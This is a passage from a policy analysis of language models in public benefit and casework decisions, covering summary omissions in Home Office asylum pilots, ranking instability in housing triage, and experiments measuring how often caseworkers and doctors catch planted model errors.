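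If a language model drafts rules and a fixed engine applies them, people can read and test the rules for mistakes before anyone relies on them. Simpson and colleagues make this argument for their own product, which works this way. The argument is good, and the approach is better than letting a model interpret the law afresh in every case, but it depends on someone finding the mistakes before release. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes another system for turning policy into rules, warns that ambiguous language can produce rules that are plausible but incorrect. Those are the mistakes a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss.

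### Questions that need judgement

Rules can settle whether $1,935 is below $2,960 or whether an appeal arrived within 90 days, but no matter how carefully an agency codes them, they can't settle questions of good cause or credibility, or whether a back injury prevents someone from doing a particular kind of work.

German hospitals, which Bae uses as a comparison, need a minimum volume of certain procedures, but some decisions depend on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share still entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions. A program that only compared volumes with the threshold would have got many of those cases wrong.

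Software needs a value to work with, so a designer may reduce the question of why someone quit to a box marked "good cause: yes or no". Suppose a father quits because his employer moved him to night shifts and he couldn't find child care. The model reads his letter and enters "no". The rule engine then correctly applies the penalty for quitting without good cause, but the model has already settled the only question in dispute. To keep the decision from the model, the design has to reserve such boxes for an official, even though filling them in looks like preparation.

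The same subject can require judgement in one program and only a lookup in another. Disability needs judgement when someone has to assess what a person can do, but a program that accepts an existing disability award only has to look it up. If Noon's attorney is right that Michigan already had the evidence, her case needed a reliable lookup more than an official's good judgement. An agency could record whether each field's value came from a document, an earlier decision or a person's judgement, and let the model supply only values it can copy from a document or earlier decision.

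### Which checks catch a false input?

Range checks catch absurd values. A monthly wage of $90,000 on a SNAP application should stop the case, but $3,870 is an ordinary wage and would pass. An agency could tighten the range enough to catch the doubled income, but it would then also stop many correct applications. Range checks are also unlikely to catch small mistakes near a limit. Under Louisiana's manual, a household subject to the gross income limit is ineligible if its income is one dollar over.

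Comparing entries on the same stub works better for the pay-period mistake. Dates fourteen days apart are inconsistent with a weekly pay period, and so are 80 hours at an ordinary hourly rate. If the stub is from the middle of May and the year-to-date total is $9,000, the parent has received ten payments of $900, which is about right for someone paid every two weeks. Weekly payments of $900 would have totaled around $17,000. This check takes little effort and needs no outside data, but it fails if the stub lacks those details or the model misreads several of them in the same way.

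Wage records, which employers file with the state each quarter, give the agency evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading. A parent earning $900 every two weeks should have about $5,850 on record for a full quarter, while misreading the pay as weekly implies $11,700. The agency should ask about a gap that large before anyone refuses the family. However, the records are months old, and they miss new jobs, most self-employment and cash work. A mismatch may only mean that the employer has cut someone's hours. Australia's Robodebt shows the danger of treating a mismatch as proof. The agency should hold the case for review, and shouldn't let the wage record overwrite a recent pay stub.

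Applicants know their own pay, so asking them is probably the best check on this particular error, as long as they can answer the question. "Do you get $900 every week or every two weeks?" is a better question than "Is your countable gross monthly income $3,870?", which invites a guess. In 2025 APHSA held focus groups with 13 current or recent SNAP recipients and reported that customers often can't see how agencies determine eligibility or calculate benefits. The groups were small and mostly urban, but the finding suggests that agencies should ask people to confirm the facts on their documents rather than the results of a calculation. The required SNAP interview is a natural time to ask. People who are ill, busy or afraid of losing help may still agree to whatever the form shows, so silence or a quick click is weak evidence that a value is right.

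APHSA's 2024 brief recommends that a person with program expertise check both the original document and the machine-readable version. This would catch the wrong pay period if the reviewer looked at the stub, but it would take up some of the time the model saved. An agency could limit the work by requiring the check only when a different reading of one extracted value would turn an approval into a refusal. For the family of three, the software could calculate the benefit with both pay periods and, because the result changes from $408 to nothing, show an official the stub before the notice goes out.

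None of these checks finds a wrongly coded rule, because the inputs in those cases are correct. They can also miss a reading error that recurs across many cases. If the model misreads the pay period on one payroll company's standard pay stub, it may record double the actual income for every applicant whose employer uses that company. An official who corrects one of these errors fixes only that case. To find the others, the agency has to keep each document with the value the model took from it and, when an official corrects a value, search for other documents with the same layout.

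## How can a summary or a queue settle a case early?

A summary can mislead an official by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. An omission is harder to spot than a misread wage, which anyone can check against the pay stub. For example, a father quits his job after his employer moves him to night shifts and he can't find child care. The state refuses him unemployment pay, and he appeals. On page 31 of the 40-page hearing transcript, he says he asked to stay on days and his manager refused. The model's summary accurately describes the schedule change, the child care problem and the resignation, but omits the request. If eligibility under the state's rules depends on whether he tried to fix the problem before quitting, that request could win him the appeal. The referee can still rule for him, but has little reason to without reading page 31.

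People also leave things out of summaries, and a tired referee who read all 40 pages might still miss the request. An agency therefore needs to know whether officials decide better or worse with a summary than without one. The closest published government test comes from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which tried language-model summaries on asylum cases. In these cases the official decides whether someone can safely return home, not whether they get a benefit, and a wrong refusal can lead to their death. But the task resembles deciding an unemployment appeal or a disability claim, because the official has to judge a long personal account and give reasons.

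### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Two decision-making units tried each tool, and a comparison group of officials worked without it.

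| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each round | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

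The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that officials took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the official was writing the decision.

Specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and those cases went ahead without the tool. Of the officials who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. Critics often quote the finding that 23% of users, or six of the 26 respondents, were not fully confident in the summaries.

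The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said the summaries saved little time as a result. References would let an official check a summary's statements against the transcript, but they wouldn't reveal omissions.

Reviewers assessed the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. Similar proportions passed with and without each tool, and none of the faults they recorded in the summary pilot related to the tool. This is the pilots' best evidence for a containment design, because it concerns the decisions rather than officials' opinions of the software.

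However, the Home Office didn't publish the size of these samples, and the comparison group for summaries had only 95 cases to draw on. Even if reviewers had checked every case in both groups, a pilot of this size would usually have missed an increase from, say, 10% to 14% in the share of decisions they found fault with. The department refused a request for more information about the evaluation, and the UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

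Specialists also removed the summaries most likely to mislead officials before officials saw them, so the pilot tested only summaries that an expert had already checked. An agency could keep this check permanently, but the experts' time would use up some of the 23 minutes.

To check for over-reliance, the Home Office interviewed officials, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision or could do so. An official who missed a fact because the summary omitted it would say the same, since they wouldn't know the fact existed. The officials' answer is also hard to reconcile with the survey, in which most users said the summary helped them understand the case. Researchers can test for over-reliance better by planting errors in summaries and counting how many officials notice.

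The department also acknowledged that officials logged their own times, that fewer than half of the summary tool's first-round users answered the survey, and that the units weren't representative. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards.

### Does a duty to read the file solve the problem?

The department's main reply is that officials must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Norris (2026) said this in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, and added that regular quality checks assess whether officials considered every supporting document.

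Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that both tools generate text that the official reads before deciding, so requiring a person to make the final decision doesn't remove the tools' influence. They add that officials don't have to verify the output against the original. This can be true even if officials must read the transcript, because that rule doesn't require them to compare it with the summary. An official who reads the summary first may also read the transcript looking for the story they already expect.

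The time saving makes the department's reply harder to accept. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because some officials described the summary as a refresher, so it may have spared them from rereading a transcript they had already read in full. People also read faster when they know what a case is about. But the Home Office didn't report how much of each transcript officials read, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the saving was harmless or risky.

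### From pilot to daily use

The summary tool became operational on April 27, as Norris confirmed in an answer on April 28. On April 20, he had told Parliament that both tools were "in use", but added that the department had not yet rolled out the summary tool. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that opposes the tools, gave January 2026 as the planned date for a full rollout. Officials have had the search tool since July 2025, according to the group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

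Specialists now check only a sample of the summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% at the first check. They rechecked 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the 203. Both rates are above the pilot's 9%, although the specialists may not have applied the same standard.

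The current standard is poor at catching omissions. According to Illingworth, who quotes the department's replies to information requests, a summary fails if it is useless for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for a bad score on that question. The summary of the father's hearing could pass, since everything in it is accurate and it gives a fair idea of the dispute.

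Campaigners estimate that the 203 summaries were about 0.3% of the total, assuming the tool summarised an interview in each of roughly 70,000 cases. The department hasn't published the real number. Even so, most summaries now reach officials without the check that every summary got in the pilot. Officials can report bad ones to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced just 10,000 summaries and a tenth were unfit for use, officials would have received 1,000 bad ones, which would mean they rarely notice the faults or rarely report them.

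The applicant is often the only person who would immediately see that a summary leaves out something important. But the department doesn't tell applicants about the tool or show them the summary, so they can't supply what is missing. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) raised this lack of disclosure as a possible breach of data protection law.

The search tool now gets less scrutiny than the summary tool. Norris said in April that experts were still testing it, but the Electronic Immigration Network reports that his successor confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department's latest position is that the tools only help officials navigate interview records and policy information, and that it will publish updated evaluations.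 The borders inspector, who found last year that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied", is considering an inspection. Open Rights Group identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is well behind today's best models, so a newer model might leave out less.

### What summaries of long case files miss

An asylum interview is a single document, but many social services keep a file that grows for months, and what matters in it can change. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on such files at a Canadian child welfare agency. Like asylum, child welfare isn't a benefit, but benefit caseworkers keep similar notes.

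The agency sets goals for each family, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers gave the model 6,031 notes from 100 cases. The model had to summarise each note, then use the summary to judge whether the family was working towards a given goal. One researcher read the same notes and answered the same question, consulting agency staff about the unclear ones.

On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the human reader scored 0.60 for cases that closed within about five months, 0.40 for those that lasted roughly eight months to a year, and 0.47 for the longest. Notes in the long cases had about as many words as the others, so note length didn't explain the lower agreement. The long cases involved more court proceedings, more visits to children living away from home and more referrals to other services. The model tended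 to count notes as relevant to the goal when the human reader didn't.

In the longest cases, problems also arose that the original goals didn't cover. For example, a parent whose goal was to communicate better with a child might be under house arrest and unable to visit. A summary organised around the original goal could leave out the arrest. Similarly, if a benefit caseworker asked for a summary of someone's job search, it could leave out an eviction notice in the file because the notice wouldn't look like part of the search, even though the eviction might explain why the person stopped applying for jobs.

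Moon and colleagues conclude that the model can help track routine progress but misses developments that take a social worker's judgement to recognise, where staff would most want help. They used a small version of Llama 3.1 that could run on the agency's own equipment. Their scores combine errors in the summary with errors in the judgement that followed. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would still need to be told what the official wants to find out.

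### Drafts and flags

A draft decision shapes a case more directly than a summary because it proposes a result. People's later judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or conclusion they see, which is called *anchoring*. Suppose a claimant has to repay $1,800 in unemployment benefits and the model drafts a plan of $150 a month. An official who starts from the draft may reduce the payment to $120 and feel generous, when they might have settled on $50 if they had started from the family's budget.

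The draft also supplies reasons. A referee who has to explain from scratch why the father was refused benefits must say what he did to keep his job, and may find his request to stay on day shifts temporarily. If the draft already explains why he lacked good cause, the referee can sign it without searching the file. To rule for him, they have to find the evidence and write the opposing argument themselves. Supplied reasons can also improve decisions when the draft is right. A draft that found good cause and cited page 31 would help a hurried referee reach the correct result.

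Flags, by contrast, usually leave the conclusion open but invite suspicion. Suppose a tool flags a mother's SNAP case for possible unreported income because her bank statement shows a $400 deposit. The money is a loan from her sister. The caseworker asks for a signed letter, the sister is slow to send it, and the agency closes the case for missing paperwork. Nobody decided that the mother had hidden income, but she wouldn't have lost her benefits without the flag.

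A risk label can change which household people choose to help. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Kube and colleagues, in which 458 online participants decided which of two homeless households should get a scarce place in longer-term housing. Some also saw a label rating each household's risk of becoming homeless again as low, medium or high. The labels carried no instruction, but they nudged undecided people towards helping the household at lower risk and strengthened the preferences of people who already leaned one way. The participants weren't caseworkers, who know more about the services and may be harder to sway.

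### Who waits, and who never gets a review

Suppose a family has $40 in the bank, qualifies for SNAP's 7-day service, and writes on its application that it is "between paychecks". If the model treats this as a sign that the parents have steady jobs, it may put the application in the ordinary 30-day queue, and the family could wait more than three extra weeks for food money. Nobody has denied the application, so the family gets no letter about the mistake.

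When there isn't enough for everyone, a low place in the queue amounts to a refusal. Similarly, the EU's highest court held in its SCHUFA ruling that a credit score can itself be a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Pokharel and colleagues tested whether language models can consistently rank people for scarce housing, using real assessments of homeless people in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024. Each person or family had answered questions about things like health and where they slept, and local services used official scores based on the answers to help decide who should come first.

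The researchers showed a model two households at a time and asked which should get the more intensive help. They covered about 40% of all possible pairs among 698 households, or roughly 97,000 comparisons. A standard method then turned these choices into a full ranking, in which a household rises when the model picks it over others that rank highly. They ran the process twice with each of two models and compared the rankings by correlation, where 1 means that both runs put everyone in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

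| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek-7B, run 1 against run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one list could therefore be far down the other, although none of its answers had changed. The questions that most affected the rankings also differed between runs and sometimes included ones that people had left blank.

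The models' rankings barely matched the official ones, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the models, because critics say the official questionnaire is biased and oversimplifies people's needs. The models' rankings were also poor predictors of who received intensive help. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the main official score reached about 0.69 for single adults and the better model about 0.62. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than chance, partly because a placement depends on which housing is available.

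Both models were small and are now old. The researchers chose them because they could run on local computers, which kept the questionnaires private. In a separate test, they asked larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, about ten published pairs of households, ten times per pair. Those models mostly gave the same answer each time. The unstable rankings may therefore be largely a problem of small models, although ten short profiles are much easier to compare than hundreds of long questionnaires.

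The larger models disagreed about whom to help, and better software may not fix that. When they saw only the risk labels, GPT-3.5 gave the place to the household at higher risk about 94% of the time, while every other model leaned towards the household at lower risk. Either policy is defensible, since the first helps those in greatest need and the second helps those more likely to stay housed. But an agency that switched models could reverse its priorities without any official deciding to.

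Triage to find errors leaves some cases unreviewed. Suppose the agency forgot to deduct a retired woman's medical costs, so her SNAP benefit is too low. If the tool mainly looks for unreported income, it is unlikely to flag her case, and she may not know she is owed more. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 100 errors, the tool flagged 170 cases and found 80 of the errors. Staff who reviewed 170 cases at random would find only about 17, so the tool makes far better use of their time. But random selection gives every case a 17% chance of review. If staff review only flagged cases, they will not see the 20 errors the tool missed, and nothing in the agency's records will show that those errors exist.

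## Do officials catch the model's mistakes?

An agency can't work out its catch rate, the share of the model's errors that officials correct, from ordinary records because they don't show which outputs were wrong. They do show the override rate, the share of outputs that officials change, which is easy to mistake for the catch rate. Suppose an office receives 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong. If officials change 150 drafts but only 10 of those were wrong, they have caught a fifth of the errors and changed 140 drafts that were right, even though the 15% override rate makes them look suitably independent. A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Officials in Poland's employment service rarely changed the category that software assigned to a jobless person, which would be fine if the software was nearly always right.

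Doctors' edits to AI-written notes are similarly hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-written visit notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. The doctor with the lowest average may have received excellent drafts or may not have read them.

To measure how often people catch a model's mistakes, researchers have to know the right answers in advance and control which outputs are wrong. One experiment has done this with questions about SNAP.

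### The Los Angeles experiment

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, such as whether an older client on Social Security can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers made the questions hard on purpose by basing them on errors that agencies commonly make. At least two experts who had worked as SNAP auditors confirmed the correct answer to each question.

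The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to see only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing, but the researchers had generated them beforehand with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. With expert help, they picked the most useful correct suggestion for every question and, for 35 questions, the most plausible wrong one. This let them set how often the chatbot was right, from 53% of the time for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

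| Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Average share of questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Even the worst chatbots helped on average, and the best raised accuracy by 27 percentage points with suggestions only a few lines long. The suggestions saved almost no time, as the typical question took 37 seconds with one and 38 without.

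### What the wrong suggestions did

The averages combine questions where the chatbot was right with questions where it was wrong. To separate them, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion, and about 18% with a wrong one.

That last figure is a catch rate, and deference only partly explains why it is so low. Caseworkers working alone got 62% of these questions wrong, so many of those who accepted a bad suggestion had no better answer of their own. The chatbot's bad suggestions cut the share of correct answers roughly in half, from 38% to 18%.

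Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions. Caseworkers got 75% of these right without help, and a wrong suggestion reduced that by about two thirds. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

By these numbers, a chatbot has to be more accurate to help on easy questions than on hard ones. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, to 85%, while a wrong one lowered it by about 50. The chatbot therefore has to be right five times for every mistake, or about 83% of the time, to break even. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 45 points, and a wrong one could lower it by at most 22, because people working alone got only 22% right. A chatbot that was right a third of the time would therefore be useful on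 those questions.

The real chatbot that inspired the experiment is close to the break-even point for easy questions. The company Nava built it for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a set of those questions when it had to reply in its own words. A stronger model would exceed the break-even point by a wider margin.

Caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good chatbots and bad ones. The best predictor of a caseworker's score was how accurate they believed the chatbot to be, and experience was a much weaker predictor. Even the worst chatbot did slightly better than the average caseworker alone, so trusting it was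 a good policy even for caseworkers who had no grounds to.

Gosciak and colleagues say they studied caseworkers instead of clients partly because trained professionals can stop inaccurate answers from reaching clients. On these questions, the caseworkers did so less than a fifth of the time.

### Why better suggestions stopped helping

Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time. Beyond that, the caseworkers lagged behind the chatbot, and above 90% the gap was wide. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people consistently perform worse than the help they are given.

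Each question had one correct answer, so a caseworker with a perfect chatbot could only go wrong by rejecting its suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got 65% right, compared with 22% without help. They still rejected the correct answer about a third of the time, even though these were the questions they knew least about.

As the model improves, a larger share of caseworkers' mistakes comes from rejecting correct suggestions. We can illustrate this by applying the averages from the 35 questions to 1,000 similar ones. Without help, caseworkers would get 380 right. If 80% of the suggestions were correct, they would get about 620 right, with 163 mistakes after a wrong suggestion and 217 after a correct one. If 98% were correct, they would get 718 right, with 16 mistakes after a wrong suggestion and 266 after a correct one.

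Gosciak and colleagues conclude that unused correct suggestions are "the much larger problem", and they are right about average accuracy. But the two kinds of mistake differ for a benefit agency, because different caseworkers reject good advice on different questions, while a model that misreads a rule can mislead all of them at once.

The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of trust in the chatbot. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) points to another cause. In its online fact-checking experiment, people also gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The same official can therefore rely too little on the model for one claim, by sticking to a mistaken hunch, and too much for the next, by approving a confidently worded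 draft with little checking.

A chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time would have beaten the caseworkers who used it by about 20 points if it had answered the questions itself. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for public bodies, recommends that agencies effectively bar people from interfering with a system's output where the system clearly outperforms them. This is sensible for a rule engine's arithmetic, which officials should not adjust by feel, but less convincing for a language model working on a claim. The experiment supplied the client's circumstances and a short list of possible answers, while much of the work on a real claim is finding out those circumstances. An agency also has to establish that the model is better on the agency's own cases, not just on a test.

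### Would the same happen in a benefit office?

Errors were probably harder to catch in the experiment than they would be at work. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find and asked participants not to consult Google, another chatbot or any other outside help, whereas an official can open the policy manual. The experiment also made the chatbot's help look better than it would be in practice, because nobody had to write a prompt and the researchers chose the best of the correct suggestions.

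The participants were nonprofit caseworkers, not the officials who decide claims. Nonprofit caseworkers may deal with a dozen or more programs, and only about half of the questions resembled situations they met from day to day. Government eligibility workers have more training on SNAP and cover fewer programs. They should do better unaided, but more of the questions would be easy for them, and wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Repeating the experiment with them would be very useful.

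The participants' answers had no real consequences, and 37% of participants failed a question that checked whether they were reading carefully, though the accuracy of those who failed didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. Some groups were also small. Only 17 caseworkers saw suggestions that were between 80% and 93% accurate, so the point where the plateau begins is a rough estimate.

In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County during a 14-week field pilot of Nava's chatbot. This version answered live questions and linked to its sources, and caseworkers could choose whether to use it. About 65% did, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time. It was higher at sites that take in many clients quickly than at sites that manage cases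 over the long term, and the heaviest users worked where managers kept encouraging its use and colleagues helped each other.

According to the pilot's summary, the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. This is roughly the relative gain in the experiment, where caseworkers with suggestions scored 70% and those without scored 49%. It isn't evidence that clients in the field got better answers. At one prompt a week, the chatbot can't have helped or harmed most of them much.

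Low use is also less likely in a containment design, because the summary or draft arrives attached to the case and the official has to deal with it, whereas a caseworker can ignore a chatbot by not opening it.

### Officials who ignored the machine

Child-welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly carried on as before when they were shown a risk score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of abuse or neglect. For a randomly assigned subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. The score came from a statistical model rather than a language model.

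Each team looked at the score only after reviewing the family's history, reading the new report and reaching an initial view. If the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. If it contradicted their view, they usually explained why the score must be wrong. One team declined to investigate despite a score of 19. Teams dismissed scores in the middle of the range as useless. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

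Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall. Both changed from closing a report to looking into it. This fits a cautious official's incentives, since closing a case after seeing a score of 20 is hard to defend.

The workers had a good reason to discount the scores, which were based on past records and left out anything in the new report, such as a fresh injury. But they knew little about how the model worked, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. The study had no correct answers to compare their decisions with, so it shows that officials can resist a machine's output, but not whether the children were better or worse off for it. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool.

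Radiologists have shown a similar reluctance, with clearer consequences. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The experiment predates today's models, but it suggests that an accurate tool may not be enough to improve decisions.

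### Do people defer to a machine more than to a colleague?

The Los Angeles experiment can't show whether caseworkers follow a chatbot's wrong answers more than a person's, because every suggestion came from a chatbot. They might have followed a supervisor's wrong answers just as readily. Two other studies make the comparison directly.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) reports three experiments, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each, and finds no general automation bias. Participants overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, and they were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert. But they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, a pattern the paper calls *selective adherence*. This pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, which tested Dutch civil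 servants shortly after a widely publicized scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

Selective adherence would be hard to spot in a benefit office, because an official who rejects half of the model's fraud flags looks like a careful reviewer. If the flags they accept are mostly about immigrants, the outcome is less fair than if they had accepted flags at random. In a review of research on AI in government, Zerilli and colleagues also found some evidence that officials followed an algorithm when it confirmed what they already suspected.

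Teachers in Greece deferred more to AI than to a colleague, but only when the mark they were shown was too low. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, as the work deserved an 8 half the time and a 2 the other half. Teachers also had a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

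| Mark the work deserved | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 (the 5 was too lenient) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22%. The small difference for lenient marks could easily be due to chance. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, but by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh, as if they took severity as a sign of competence.

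If officials behave the same way, they would be more likely to let a wrongful refusal stand when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, but the source would make no difference for wrongful grants. This is speculative because marking homework is different from deciding a claim. It is still worth testing because a wrongful refusal immediately deprives a family of benefits, while a wrongful grant costs the agency money.

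The table also shows that teachers corrected only part of the error in the starting mark, whether or not it was attributed to AI. The starting mark was three points off, and teachers still ended up between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the fair mark, even though the evidence was on the page. Officials may likewise correct only part of the error in a colleague's draft, but a colleague writes far fewer drafts than a model.

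### Doctors who review advice and drafts

Medicine has the best experiments on professionals who work with text from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

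The doctors given the flawed advice scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if the other cases were unaffected, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. These doctors did worse despite the training, and even though they were free to ignore the advice and use other resources.

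Another trial in Pakistan shows why an agency might still want the help. According to the university LUMS, the trial had 58 doctors, and those using GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. The two trials had different doctors and cases, so they don't show that half-wrong advice is better than none. But they fit the pattern from Los Angeles, where good advice brought large gains and bad advice brought real losses.

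Many officials will get something closer to a draft that needs only a click to send. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply ready to edit, as described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Four of the replies contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies without changing a word, and between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal with an error adequately, according to a summary by epocrates. That implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error in it, Medical Economics reports. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The simulation had no comparison group, so we don't know how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

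A small trial at Kyoto University Hospital did include that comparison, and its result is more encouraging. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 doctors write discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. Some edited a model's drafts and others started from a template. Specialists who didn't know which was which rated the edited drafts higher than the doctors' own documents on most aspects of quality. They rated unedited drafts lowest, so the doctors' editing improved them. With a draft, summaries took about a minute less and referrals about a minute more, but either difference could be chance. The hospital's eye department helped develop the tool. The trial also didn't plant errors, so it can't show what share of a model's mistakes doctors catch.

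In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one that described a splint and dressing nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from that draft, all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. The audit also found six omissions, but doctors writing by hand usually left out the same details, so most were probably minor.

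Reviewers have also caught many mistakes in medical notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on software that writes up medical appointments, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition.

| Reviewers | Error | How many they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, Los Angeles | Plausible wrong answer about SNAP | About 18% |
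| Primary care doctors | Planted error in a reply to a patient | About 25% to 35% |
| Emergency doctors | Invented treatment in a discharge note | 5 of 6 doctors |
| People checking dictated notes | Significant speech-recognition errors | A reduction of about 88% |

### Why do the results differ so much?

The reviewer's own knowledge of the case explains much of why some mistakes are caught and others missed. A doctor who has the patient's record knows whether it mentions a splint, and someone checking a dictated note can often see that a misheard word makes no sense. The Los Angeles caseworkers had to check a suggestion about an obscure deduction against what they remembered of the rules. By the same reasoning, an official who interviewed a family is more likely to catch a draft that gets the family's circumstances wrong than one that misstates an exception the official has never used.

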